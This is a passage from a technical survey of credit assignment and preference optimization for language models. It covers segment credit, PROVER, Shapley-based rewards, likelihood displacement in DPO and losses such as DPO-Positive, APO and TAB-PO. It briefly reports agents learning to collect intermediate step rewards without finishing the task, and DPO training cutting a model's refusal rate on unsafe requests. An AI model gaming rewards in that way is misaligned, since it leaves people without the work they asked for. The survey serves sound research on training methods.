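Segment credit adds 9.3 points when training uses all tokens but only 3.1 when it is restricted to uncertain ones, so most of the 11-point gain over ordinary GRPO doesn't require estimating which segments helped. Guo and colleagues suggest that uncertain tokens are the most likely to affect the reasoning, and that ignoring the others may also reduce overfitting. If it does, part of the gain has little to do with credit assignment.

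For longer solutions, sampling separately at every boundary takes too much compute, so another version of the method samples a tree of responses. The policy generates six openings, six continuations of each, and six endings of each of those, which gives 216 complete responses with many shared prefixes. The value of a branch is the average result of the responses below it, and its credit is that value minus the average for its siblings. This is the same quantity as before, because the siblings' average estimates the value of their shared prefix. The policy also trains on the samples instead of discarding them.

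On a set of 500 competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 73.6% with a response limit of about 2,000 tokens, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the scores were 82.8% and 75.2%. With about 32,000, they were 84.8% and 84.0%, and the model had scored 83.8% before either kind of training. The method therefore seems to have taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens more than to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Good credit assignment could still explain the shorter responses, since segments that make no progress receive no credit.

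### How often does whole-response credit have the wrong sign?

In *FORKGRPO*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often whole-response credit disagrees with segment credit. They sampled eight continuations from the prompt and eight from each of three later points in a response, then compared the averages at neighbouring points. They used a diffusion language model, which fills in masked positions and can in principle do so in any order. During this training it worked from left to right, so the calculation was much the same as for an ordinary model, but the disagreement rates may differ.

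During the first ten training updates on grade-school problems, 8% to 38% of the segments in failed responses appeared to raise the chance of success, but whole-response training would penalize them. In successful responses, 1% to 5% of segments appeared to lower that chance. Whole-response credit can also be zero, as in GRPO when every response to a prompt gets the same reward. Among responses with almost no whole-response credit, 3% to 17% had at least one segment where the estimated value changed.

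These figures depend only on the sign of a segment's credit, so the step "10 × 6 = 60" would count as wrongly penalized even though its credit is only +0.02. Some of the disagreements must also be noise. In a separate check, the sign of a segment's credit with eight continuations matched the sign with 32 in 92.3% of cases, and with two continuations in 74.4%. The smaller samples came from the same 32 continuations, which makes the agreement look better than it would with fresh ones.

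A theorem in the same paper gives a condition under which noisy segment credit is better than one shared number. Let $H$ be the typical variance of the true credits within a response. If the reward is 1 or 0, segment estimates are guaranteed to have a lower average squared error than any shared credit when there are more than $0.5/H$ continuations per prefix. The credits in our example have a variance of about 0.096, so six continuations per prefix would be enough if other responses were similar. If credits typically differed from their average by only 0.05, more than 200 would be needed for the guarantee. This is a worst-case bound, and fewer would often be enough, but it explains why segment credit is most useful when a few steps decide the result.

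ForkGRPO also shrinks estimates that are small compared with their likely error. With its settings, an exact estimate of −0.67 for the multiplication would keep about 88% of its size, while the +0.02 for the first step would keep less than 1%. This removes some noise, but it also discards small contributions that are real.

The training results were less clear than the diagnostic. Jia, Zhou and colleagues took a model that had already had similar training and ran ten more updates, with five random seeds per method. Training on segment credit alone gave 89.45% accuracy, training only on comparisons of alternative continuations from the same points gave 89.69%, and using both gave 90.31%. Correcting the signs of segments wasn't enough to beat the simpler comparison of continuations, although the version with segment credit alone updated only one response per prompt and so had less text to learn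 from.

### Letting a judge choose what to measure

If only a few segments matter, measuring all of them wastes samples. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) presents PROVER, a method that has a language model choose a segment and then checks the choice by sampling continuations. PROVER trains agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many turns. The paper tests it on household chores in a text simulation, online shopping and answering questions with a search engine.

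For each task where at least one but fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, the judge reads a successful attempt and searches the failed ones for recurring difficulties. It then selects up to four consecutive turns that may explain the success. The software restores the simulation to its state before and after those turns and runs eight continuations from each state. If the success rate is higher from the later state, the method adds the difference to the ordinary GRPO credit of the tokens in those turns, so the judge doesn't set the size of the bonus.

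| Average score over three tasks | 2-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as PROVER | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Segment Policy Optimization, separate continuations | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| Segment Policy Optimization, tree | 42.4% | 60.4% |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

The second row rules out extra sampling as the only reason PROVER did better. Segment Policy Optimization did worse than plain GRPO with the smaller model and about the same with the larger, so its gains in mathematics didn't carry over. Jung and colleagues also replaced the judge with a random choice of segment and kept the check. With the larger model, the average fell to 59.7%, slightly below GRPO. On the search task, random segments passed the check 19.5% of the time, compared with 58.5% to 72.4% for segments chosen by various judges. Measuring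 a segment's contribution accurately apparently helped little when the segment was poorly chosen. The reported scores come from repeated evaluations of the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results would change if the models were trained again.

PROVER is biased because it keeps positive estimates and discards negative ones. If a segment has no effect and the chance of success is 50%, eight continuations from each side of it will show an improvement about 40% of the time. Such a segment sometimes gets a bonus by luck but never gets an offsetting penalty. The method also uses only successful attempts, so it can reward a good decision but can't locate the mistake that ruined a failed attempt.

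### Does finer credit train better models?

*ProCredit* (2026) compares credit for each turn with credit for each token, using the same measure of an agent's progress for both. Turn-level credit led to task completion 8.3 points higher with a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points higher with a 9-billion-parameter one. The two tied with a 35-billion-parameter model. With the smallest model, token-level credit also did worse than GRPO. It divided the same reward among tokens without adding information about any of them, which shows that smaller units don't help by themselves.

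Even when smaller segments come with new measurements, the benefit seems to level off quickly. Guo and colleagues found that cutting after every two uncertain tokens was only slightly better than cutting after every five, while cutting after every hundred was much worse. With a fixed number of samples, more segments also mean fewer continuations for each. ForkGRPO reached 90.3% with eight samples at each of four points, 89.9% with four at each of eight, and 89.1% when it used all 32 for complete responses.

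Extra feedback on intermediate steps can also make training worse. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit videos. Rewarding only the final result raised the overall score from 0.284 to 0.413. Adding a constant reward for intermediate steps lowered performance on all but one type of task, which the paper links to agents learning to collect step rewards without finishing the task. Gradually reducing the step reward gave the best score, 0.447. The failure shows that a more detailed signal can be less accurate about what we want, but it isn't evidence against Monte Carlo credit, because the step rewards came from a process reward model and not from measured changes in value.

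### What a change in value leaves out

Suppose the policy writes a segment $a$ with probability $p$, and let $V_{\text{other}}$ be the average value after the alternatives it might have written. The definition of credit then becomes

$$A(s,a) = (1-p)\,\big[V(s+a) - V_{\text{other}}\big]$$

The credit for "42" is therefore 0.27 × 0.92, or about 0.25. If the policy learned to write "42" 99% of the time, its credit would fall below 0.01, even though replacing it with "41" would lower the value by as much as before. Low credit can therefore mean that a segment was unimportant or that it was almost certain to appear. Giving near-certain steps low credit is sensible for reinforcement learning, since making them more likely would gain little. A step pair compares "42" directly with "41", so its gap in value stays at 0.92 however likely "42" is.

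Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tried to separate these two cases. They took 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and sampled 100 continuations from the start of each sentence. They kept only the alternatives whose first sentence meant something different from the original and measured how far the model's final answers shifted. This measures how much a sentence changes the answer, whether for better or worse.

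Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier idea had more influence than calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four to get 20, which is wrong because the first 6 has a leading zero when written as four binary digits. Its chance of answering correctly was falling until the thirteenth sentence, where it decided to convert the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. The model had to do the conversion to get the right answer, 19, but deciding to convert had already made that answer likely.

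A model may also state the same fact twice, or have two independent ways of reaching an answer. Removing either one then changes little, so both get low credit even though the answer needs at least one of them. Bogdan and colleagues say their analysis doesn't fully handle this problem.

When one segment's value depends on another, the order in which we measure them changes how much credit each one gets. Suppose a travel answer recommends a train and explains how to book it. A reward model scores the recommendation alone at 0.2, the booking instructions alone at 0.1, and both together at 1. If we measure from left to right, the recommendation gets 0.2 and the instructions get 0.8. If we measure in the opposite order, the instructions get 0.1 and the recommendation gets 0.9.

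Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, settle this by averaging each segment's contribution over all possible orders. The recommendation gets 0.55 and the instructions get 0.45. This is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, segments with equal contributions get equal shares, segments that contribute nothing get nothing, and the shares from two separate scores can be added together. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to divide a reward model's score among the tokens, phrases or sentences of a response. An exact calculation for 20 segments would need over a million scores, so *SCAR* groups neighbouring segments and uses an approximation that requires computation proportional to the square of the number of segments.

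The resulting credits can be negative even in a response that scores well, as with the phrase "disturbing to sit through" in an otherwise admiring film review. In tests on small models, a judge preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training in 61.2% of comparisons, and its answers to general instructions in 56.3%. Cao and colleagues also prove that dividing the reward this way leaves the best policy unchanged, but the same would be true if they divided it evenly among all the tokens. The proof therefore doesn't show that the shares are right.

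Shapley values also depend on what replaces the missing segments. Cao and colleagues note that ideally the policy would rewrite them, but for practical reasons they leave blanks. The shares therefore describe how a reward model scores text with blanks in it, and a reward model trained on complete responses may score such text oddly. The method wouldn't work for the arithmetic example, because a program that checks only the final answer gives the same score with or without "7 × 6 = 41".

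## What does the training loss do with two responses that differ in one edit?

Suppose we replace the faulty step in a response with a better one and keep the old ending, so that the chosen and rejected responses differ in only one place. With DPO, the text before the edit drops out of the loss, but the text after it does not, so training can change the model at more than the edited step.

### Prefix, edit and ending

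Let $s$ be the shared prefix, $a_w$ the corrected segment, $a_l$ the faulty one and $e$ the ending. DPO lowers its loss by widening the margin, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. We can split the margin by position:

$$\beta\Big[\underbrace{\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w\mid s)}-\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l\mid s)}}_{\text{edit}}+\underbrace{\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(e\mid s+a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid s+a_w)}-\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(e\mid s+a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid s+a_l)}}_{\text{ending}}\Big]$$

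When two responses share a prefix, the prefix's log-ratios cancel, and so do their gradients (the directions of parameter change that increase them fastest). The loss therefore doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of the shared step "10 × 6 = 60".

The ending has the same words in both responses, but the model gives those words different probabilities after different text, so the two terms don't cancel. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points this out for structured data records, where even a comma or a field name can have a different gradient in each response after the records diverge.

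The ending term grows when the old ending becomes more likely after the correction or less likely after the error. Both changes lower the loss without making the error itself less likely.

### An ending that belongs to the error

In the spliced pair for 17 × 6, both responses end with "60 + 41 = 101". This ending is very unlikely after "7 × 6 = 42". Suppose its log-probability in that context is −9 (about 1 in 8,000). If training raises it to −5 (about 1 in 150), the margin grows by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 at $\beta = 0.1$, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51. The table compares this with two other ways to increase the margin, using the probabilities of Policies A and B from earlier.

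| Change in the policy | Added to the margin |
|---|---|
| "42" rises from 73% to 95% and "41" falls from 27% to 5% | 0.2 |
| "60 + 41 = 101" after "42" rises from −9 to −5 in log-probability | 0.4 |
| "60 + 41 = 101" after "41" falls from 90% to 12% | 0.2 |

We built the pair to get the change in the first row. The change in the second row adds twice as much to the margin, so it lowers the loss more, but it makes the model worse because the model more often writes the wrong sum after a correct product. To add 0.4 to the margin through the edit alone, training would have to raise the chance of "42" from 73% to 99.3%.

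The gradient also pushes strongly on the ending. A model computes a raw score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. At the edit, the gradient raises the score of "42" and lowers the score of "41" by the same amount. After "7 × 6 = 42. 60 +", the model is almost certain to write "42", but the chosen response has "41" there, so the gradient raises the score of "41" and lowers that of "42" almost as strongly as it pushes at the edit. The pair therefore trains the model to prefer 42 in the multiplication and 41 in the addition. If training adjusted these scores directly, the log-probability of the misplaced "41" would at first rise nearly four times as fast as that of the correct "42", which is already likely and has less room to rise.

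An ending that suits both versions draws much less of the training signal away from the edit. Suppose a description of a photograph says "A brown dog lies on the sofa. A lamp stands in the corner", and we change "brown" to "black". The sentence about the lamp is about equally likely after either colour. If the model also processes the two contexts in much the same way, the gradients for that sentence nearly cancel, and most of the signal comes from the colour word. Equal probabilities alone don't guarantee this, because the model could compute them differently in each context.

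### Why the chosen response can become less likely

The margin can grow whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. If the chosen log-ratio falls by 1 and the rejected one falls by 3, the margin grows as much as if the chosen log-ratio had risen by 1 and the rejected one had fallen by 1. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss goes down but the chosen responses become less likely on average.

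Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues linked this problem to small edits in 2024, when they introduced DPO-Positive, a modified form of DPO. They found that the chosen response became less probable when it differed from the rejected one by only a few changes. In their analysis, the shared ending fits the chosen response better than the rejected one.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain the fall with what they call gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. After one small DPO update, the changes are approximately

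$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \propto \langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2$$

The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ measures how far an update that raises one response's log-probability also raises the other's. Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the chosen gradient and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. The chosen response's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one's by −4, so the margin grows by 3 while both responses become less likely. If we swapped the squared lengths, both would become more likely. The chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely only when the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths. Responses that share most of their tokens tend to have a large inner product.

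Yuan and colleagues then work out how each token's probability changes when the two responses differ by a single edit in the middle. In the chosen response, the tokens before the edit keep the same probability, the edited token becomes more likely, and every later token becomes less likely, so the total fall is larger when more text follows the edit.

The reason is that DPO pushes the ending up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, and each push is stronger where the ending is less expected. If the same parameters control both copies, the net push on a token is roughly its probability after the error minus its probability after the correction. With illustrative probabilities for the decisive token in each ending:

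| Ending kept in both responses | After the correction | After the error | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60 + 42 = 102", from a correct response | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| The lamp sentence | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| "60 + 41 = 101", from the faulty response | 0.0001 | 0.95 | +0.95 |

The analyses by Pal and by Yuan and colleagues cover the first row, where someone has inserted an error into a correct response. Both copies of a good ending then tend to become less likely. The rejected response in that row writes "41" but silently recovers to reach 102, so training also discourages a useful recovery. In the last row, our spliced pair, the sign reverses. The chosen response may become more likely, but largely because the model is learning a bad ending. A rise in the chosen response's probability therefore doesn't by itself show that an edited pair is working.

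Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of short messages. The chosen and rejected responses differed only in the word "Positive" or "Negative". In some runs the label stood alone, and in others both responses continued with "sentiment" or "sentiment based on my judgement". The chosen response became more likely only when nothing followed the label, and its probability fell most with the longest ending. The two sentiment words had opposing gradients, while the gradients of the shared words pointed in nearly the same direction. However, in the runs with endings, the measured gradients didn't meet the theory's condition for the chosen response's probability to fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the one-step approximation is too loose. The experiment supports the predicted pattern better than it supports the exact formula.

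### A local loss with shared parameters

We might avoid the trouble that endings cause by dropping them and comparing only "42" with "41" after the same prefix. Yuan and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with one differing token, training raises the probability of the chosen token and lowers that of the rejected one. Their proof assumes that training doesn't change the model's internal representation of the prefix.

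In a real model, that representation changes too. Razin and colleagues trained three models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" gained much of that probability. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained probability included "No" and "Never".

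The theory in *Unintentional Unalignment* describes how this can happen. The model represents the prefix and each possible next token as vectors, and a token's score is the inner product of its vector with the prefix vector. To widen the gap between the scores of "No" and "Never", training moves the prefix vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which cancels anything the two token vectors have in common.

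In a toy model, each word has two coordinates, one for how short it is and one for how affirmative it is. "No" is (1, −3), "Never" is (−1, −4) and "Yes" is (1, 3). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (2, 1). Adding this difference to the prefix vector changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −6 and "Yes" by +5. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but only "Yes" gets a higher score.

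The arithmetic example could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose training lowers the chance of "42" from 73% to 50% and of "41" from 27% to 2%, and the remaining 48% goes to other numbers. This increases the margin more than Policy A does, even though the model now gives the correct answer less often. Cutting the loss off after the edit excludes the ending from the calculation, but the update still changes parameters the model uses for other tokens and other prompts.

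The effect can be serious with full responses. Razin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training often lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another. Some of the lost probability went to compliance.

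These results don't establish that a small edit distance is the cause. On two ordinary preference data sets, Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict which pairs would reduce the chosen response's probability. A similarity measure based on the model's internal vectors predicted it much better. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of those vectors over each response, the score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

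and higher scores went with larger falls. The two sums are almost equal for a one-word edit, so its score is close to zero. Most pairs of equally long but differently written responses would probably score lower, which would put edited pairs among the riskier ones. But these data sets mostly pair separately written responses, so the experiment says little directly about splices. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies blame similar responses while measuring similarity in different ways.

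Displacement can also be harmless. If "42" loses probability to "forty-two", the answer is still right. *ECHO* (2026) describes the general loss of probability as routine, but dangerous when the released probability collects on one or a few tokens. For the spliced response that ends in 101, we would want the ending to become less likely, as long as "42" did not.

### Penalties on the whole response

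DPO-Positive reduces the margin whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, on a Polish language model, write the loss as

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]-\lambda\max(0,-h(y_w))\big)$$

where $h$ is the log-ratio as before and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They used $\beta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 2.5$. If the chosen log-ratio falls by 1 and the rejected one by 21, DPO has a margin of 1, but the penalty reduces it to −1.5. Lowering both responses then no longer pays. As Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, write the loss, $\beta$ multiplies the penalty too, so the same fall would cost only 0.125. A value of $\lambda$ therefore means little without the formula that goes with it.

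DPO-Positive's penalty usually keeps the chosen response from becoming less likely during training. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on summaries, the chosen responses became steadily more likely. *Bielik v3 Small* (2025) reports better results on Polish benchmarks with DPO-Positive than with DPO and two other methods, and *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) still uses it. But Ociepa and colleagues, who trained the Bielik models, discarded pairs whose quality scores were less than two points apart and trained mainly for style, so their results don't show how well the method works on small corrections.

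The penalty doesn't address the problem with splicing. If the chosen response becomes more likely because the model has learned to write "60 + 41" after "42", the penalty stays at zero. When the penalty is above zero, it pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen response, including that ending.

A common alternative adds ordinary supervised training on the chosen response, with weight $\alpha$, which would directly train the model to copy the spliced ending. Cho and colleagues calculate that at the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the supervised term pushes on the chosen response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. They also criticize DPO-Positive because its loss can still approach its minimum as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, even if the chosen response becomes no more likely.

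The same paper proposes Bounded-DPO, which replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. This limits how much the loss can fall when the policy makes the rejected response less likely. If the policy has half the weight in the mixture, the probability of the chosen response in a single pair can't fall below half its original value, provided that every update lowers the loss. This bound also protects the chosen response as a whole, whether or not its ending makes sense.

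Razin and colleagues obtained higher refusal rates by filtering the data than by adding supervised training. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. The same filter would probably remove many edited pairs, so it isn't much use to someone who wants nearly identical responses.

### Anchored losses

Whether we want the chosen response to become more likely depends on how good it is. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, give the example of a model that usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10 and trains on chosen answers worth 8. Making those answers more likely could make the model worse. They propose two losses, with $r = \beta h$:

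$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

APO-zero pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, and suits chosen responses that are better than the model's own. APO-down is for chosen responses that are worse, and pushes both down but the rejected one further. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the losses on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. These are the average changes in score, in percentage points, over 18 checkpoints on one version of the benchmark:

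| Source of the pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker | −0.7 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| The model's own answers | +0.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| The model's own answers and GPT-4 Turbo's light revisions of them | −1.7 | +2.9 | −5.2 |

The results with weaker models' answers and with revised answers fit the theory. With revised answers, APO-zero's best checkpoint gained 7.7 points and DPO's gained 0.6. On a later version of the benchmark, the gains were 6.0 and 5.1, so the size of APO-zero's advantage is uncertain. Choosing checkpoints by their scores on the benchmark also inflates both methods' gains.

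For edited pairs, APO-zero and APO-down target the edit less precisely than DPO does. In DPO, the prefix cancels because the chosen and rejected gradients always have equal and opposite weights. In APO-zero, the weights start out equal in size but can become unequal as $r_w$ and $r_l$ change, and training then changes the prefix's probability directly. In APO-down, this happens from the first update, because the two terms for the chosen response initially cancel and the remaining term lowers the probability of the whole rejected response, including the prefix. Training on the arithmetic pair would therefore start by making the correct "10 × 6 = 60" less likely.

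### Masking the ending

The direct way to stop training on a misplaced ending is to leave its tokens out of the loss. In the weighted-loss notation, this means setting $w_t = 0$ for every token after the edit in both responses. Only the edit term of the margin remains, so a fully masked spliced pair is equivalent to a step pair, and raising the probability of "60 + 41" after "42" does not lower the loss.

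This requires the location of the edit, which the editor knows. Yuan and colleagues propose, but don't test, a method that would learn the mask instead. Each token would have a trainable weight and would count towards the margin only if that weight exceeded a threshold. A penalty would discourage keeping too many tokens.

A learned mask could easily keep the wrong tokens in a spliced pair. It keeps the tokens that increase the margin most, and here "60 + 41 = 101" can increase it more than the correction can. A fixed mask based on the known edit avoids this, but "42" still might not become more likely, because the update changes shared parameters.

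### TAB-PO: restoring uncertain tokens

A penalty on a whole response can miss a drop in one token's probability, because increases in other tokens' probabilities offset it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply. Token-Adaptive Barrier Preference Optimization (TAB-PO) addresses this problem one token at a time.

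Fodeh and colleagues designed it for extracting structured records from text. One task, PV-Miner, is to label passages in messages between patients and clinicians. The other, SciERC, is to find scientific terms in research abstracts, the relations between them, and mentions that refer to the same thing. A long record with a wrong label may differ from the correct one by only a few tokens. The tokens that determine the score make up about 20% of a PV-Miner output and 13% of a SciERC output. Most of the rest are field names, brackets and other formatting.

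The chosen response is always the correct record. Experts supplied 40% of the preference pairs from known ambiguities. For the other 60%, Fodeh and colleagues ran the model on validation data and counted which labels it confused. They created rejected records by replacing a label with one the model often confused with it, deleting or adding a record, or changing a relation. The rejected records are still valid in form, so formatting alone doesn't distinguish them from the correct ones.

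Training adds a barrier to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\frac{\lambda}{|G|}\sum_{t\in G}-\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

$G$ is the set of chosen tokens to which the policy currently gives a probability below $\tau$. If there are none, the barrier is zero. With $\tau = 0.87$, a correct label with a probability of 60% gets extra supervised training, while a bracket with a probability of 99% doesn't. The barrier also applies to uncertain tokens in the shared prefix, which DPO can't improve directly because their gradients cancel.

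These are the F1 scores, which balance missed items against false ones, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| | PV-Miner, detailed labels | SciERC, relations | SciERC, shared references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 74.5 | 50.6 | 40.2 |
| DPO | 75.8 | 51.1 | 40.6 |
| DPO-Positive | 75.6 | 51.0 | 41.1 |
| TAB-PO | 80.6 | 56.6 | 46.2 |

Across six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, TAB-PO beat the best of six rival preference methods in 39 of 42 comparisons. On average, it scored 3.8 points higher than supervised training alone on PV-Miner and 5.8 points higher on SciERC. DPO-Positive had no consistent advantage over DPO; on shared references in SciERC, it scored 4.0 points higher with one model and 2.5 lower with another. Protecting the response's total probability was apparently not enough when a few tokens determined the score.

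Fodeh and colleagues also measured which tokens the updates affected. The barrier was most active on the tokens that affect the score, especially early in training, and those tokens received a larger share of the gradient than they did with the DPO variants. This is more direct evidence of localization than benchmark scores are.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the preference pairs. The barrier is supervised training on correct tokens, and no ablation tests it without the preference loss. Giving extra weight to the tokens known to matter added 1.5 points on PV-Miner's detailed labels with a 3-billion-parameter model, and less than a point on every other measure. Without these weights, TAB-PO already beat DPO by 7.4 points on the same labels. Much of the improvement may come from further supervised training on uncertain tokens, and a smaller part from weighting the comparison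 between responses toward the tokens that matter.

Lowering the threshold $\tau$ to 0.25, so that the barrier covered only very unlikely tokens, reduced the score on those labels from 78.1 to 48.6. The loss of protection can't fully explain this drop, because plain DPO, which has no barrier, scored 70.7.

TAB-PO can safely raise the probability of uncertain tokens because every chosen record is correct from beginning to end. The spliced arithmetic response isn't correct throughout. Its least likely tokens are in "60 + 41 = 101", after "42", and TAB-PO's barrier would make them more likely.

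## Does regenerating from a chosen point put the credit there?

In a forked pair, the model writes a new ending for each version, which avoids the mismatched ending of a spliced pair. But one version may succeed and the other fail because of something that happens long after the fork.

### Two continuations can part before the fault

Suppose we fork the arithmetic response at the very start. One continuation begins "10 × 6 = 60" and the other "Ten sixes are 60". After either opening, the model has a 70% chance of reaching 102. If it finishes both responses independently, the chance that exactly one succeeds is

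$$2 \times 0.70 \times 0.30 = 0.42$$

So 42% of these pairs have a winner and a loser even though their openings are equally good. The error comes later, perhaps where one response has "42" and the other "41", but the wording differs from the first word. The pair therefore trains the model to prefer one correct way of writing the first line over another. If the openings had been identical, they would have cancelled, and the comparison would have started closer to the error.

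Now let the first steps differ in quality, with a chance of success of $p$ after the better one and $q$ after the worse one. If we continue once from each and keep only pairs with different outcomes, the better step wins with probability

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+q(1-p)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the log-odds of success as the score. With enough pairs from the same prefix, the labels would therefore rank the steps correctly. Real data sets usually have only a few pairs per prefix, so the error rate of a single label matters:

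| Chance of success after each step | Pairs with different outcomes | Better step wins | Continuations per step for the gap to be twice its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 42% | neither is better | none would be enough |
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 38% | 63% | 148 |
| 0.97 and 0.05 ("42" and "41") | 92% | 99.8% | 1 |

A single continuation is enough to identify a decisive error, but it is unreliable for smaller differences. In the middle row, more than a third of the labels mark the worse step as better.

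Cutting off the endings and comparing only the first steps doesn't solve this by itself. If the label still comes from one finished response per step, the loss compares two equally good openings and leaves out the later text that determined the label. A forked pair at least includes the real error in the text it penalizes. A step pair assigns credit correctly only if its label reflects the quality of the step itself, which requires either a competent judge or an average over many continuations.

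Averaging over 148 continuations for each of two candidates at every step of a 20-step solution would take about 5,900 continuations. Researchers usually use far fewer. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a step-level baseline that labels each step using at least eight sampled completions. Chen, Liao and colleagues, in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, label steps with Monte Carlo tree search, which takes more of its samples from promising branches. *CPL* (2024) adds estimated advantages to the DPO loss, because the gap between two steps varies greatly from pair to pair and an ordinary label doesn't record its size.

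### Starting errors at a chosen point

*Step-Controlled DPO* begins with a solution that has the right answer and picks one of its steps at random. The model continues from there at a temperature of 1.1, which rises by 0.05 with each new step to a maximum of 1.4. The rise is gradual because jumping straight to a high temperature tended to produce garbled text. The first continuation to reach a wrong answer becomes the rejected response, and the rest of the original solution is the chosen one. Training mixes these pairs with ordinary pairs of complete solutions.

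The chosen responses are fairly reliable. In a check of 87 solutions with correct answers, 2 of 369 steps contained an error. The rejected responses are less precise, because the procedure ensures only that something goes wrong after the fork. If five steps remain and each has a 20% chance of introducing an error, the first error is in the first step after the fork in about 30% of the failed continuations. In the others, the rejected response contains at least one good step between the fork and the error, which training will discourage unless the chosen response has exactly the same text.

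The chosen endings were also all sampled at a temperature of 1, and the rejected ones all at higher temperatures. The model could therefore lower the loss by learning to avoid the odd wording that high temperatures produce, without getting better at mathematics.

The experiments include a useful control, in which ordinary DPO trained on about as many pairs as Step-Controlled DPO:

| Accuracy on competition problems | Before preference training | DPO, equal data | Step-Controlled DPO |
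|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained on solutions with code | 43.2% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 28.2% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| MathCoder-Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| InternLM2 20B | 55.8% | 57.5% | 58.1% |

Forking helped every model, but only two by more than a point. Part of the gap for MathCoder arises because DPO did worse with more data. With fewer pairs, DPO had reached 42.9%, nearly as high as Step-Controlled DPO.

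The paper also colours the tokens of a few wrong solutions by their DPO scores. One solution computes "4 less than a dozen" as 4 × (12 − 4), and only the scores from the model trained on forked pairs highlight this expression. But according to the paper, darker colours mean higher scores. That would mean training had made the error more likely, so either the explanation of the colours is wrong or the example shows the opposite of what was intended.

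### Comparing only the first wrong step

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, use a judge to find the fault and then drop the endings. They build each pair in three stages:

1. The model solves problems in numbered steps, and the researchers keep the solutions with wrong answers.
2. A person or GPT-4 checks each of these solutions step by step until the first error. That step becomes the rejected one.
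3. The model writes several new continuations from just before the error. The researchers keep those with the right answer and take the first new step from one of them as the chosen step.

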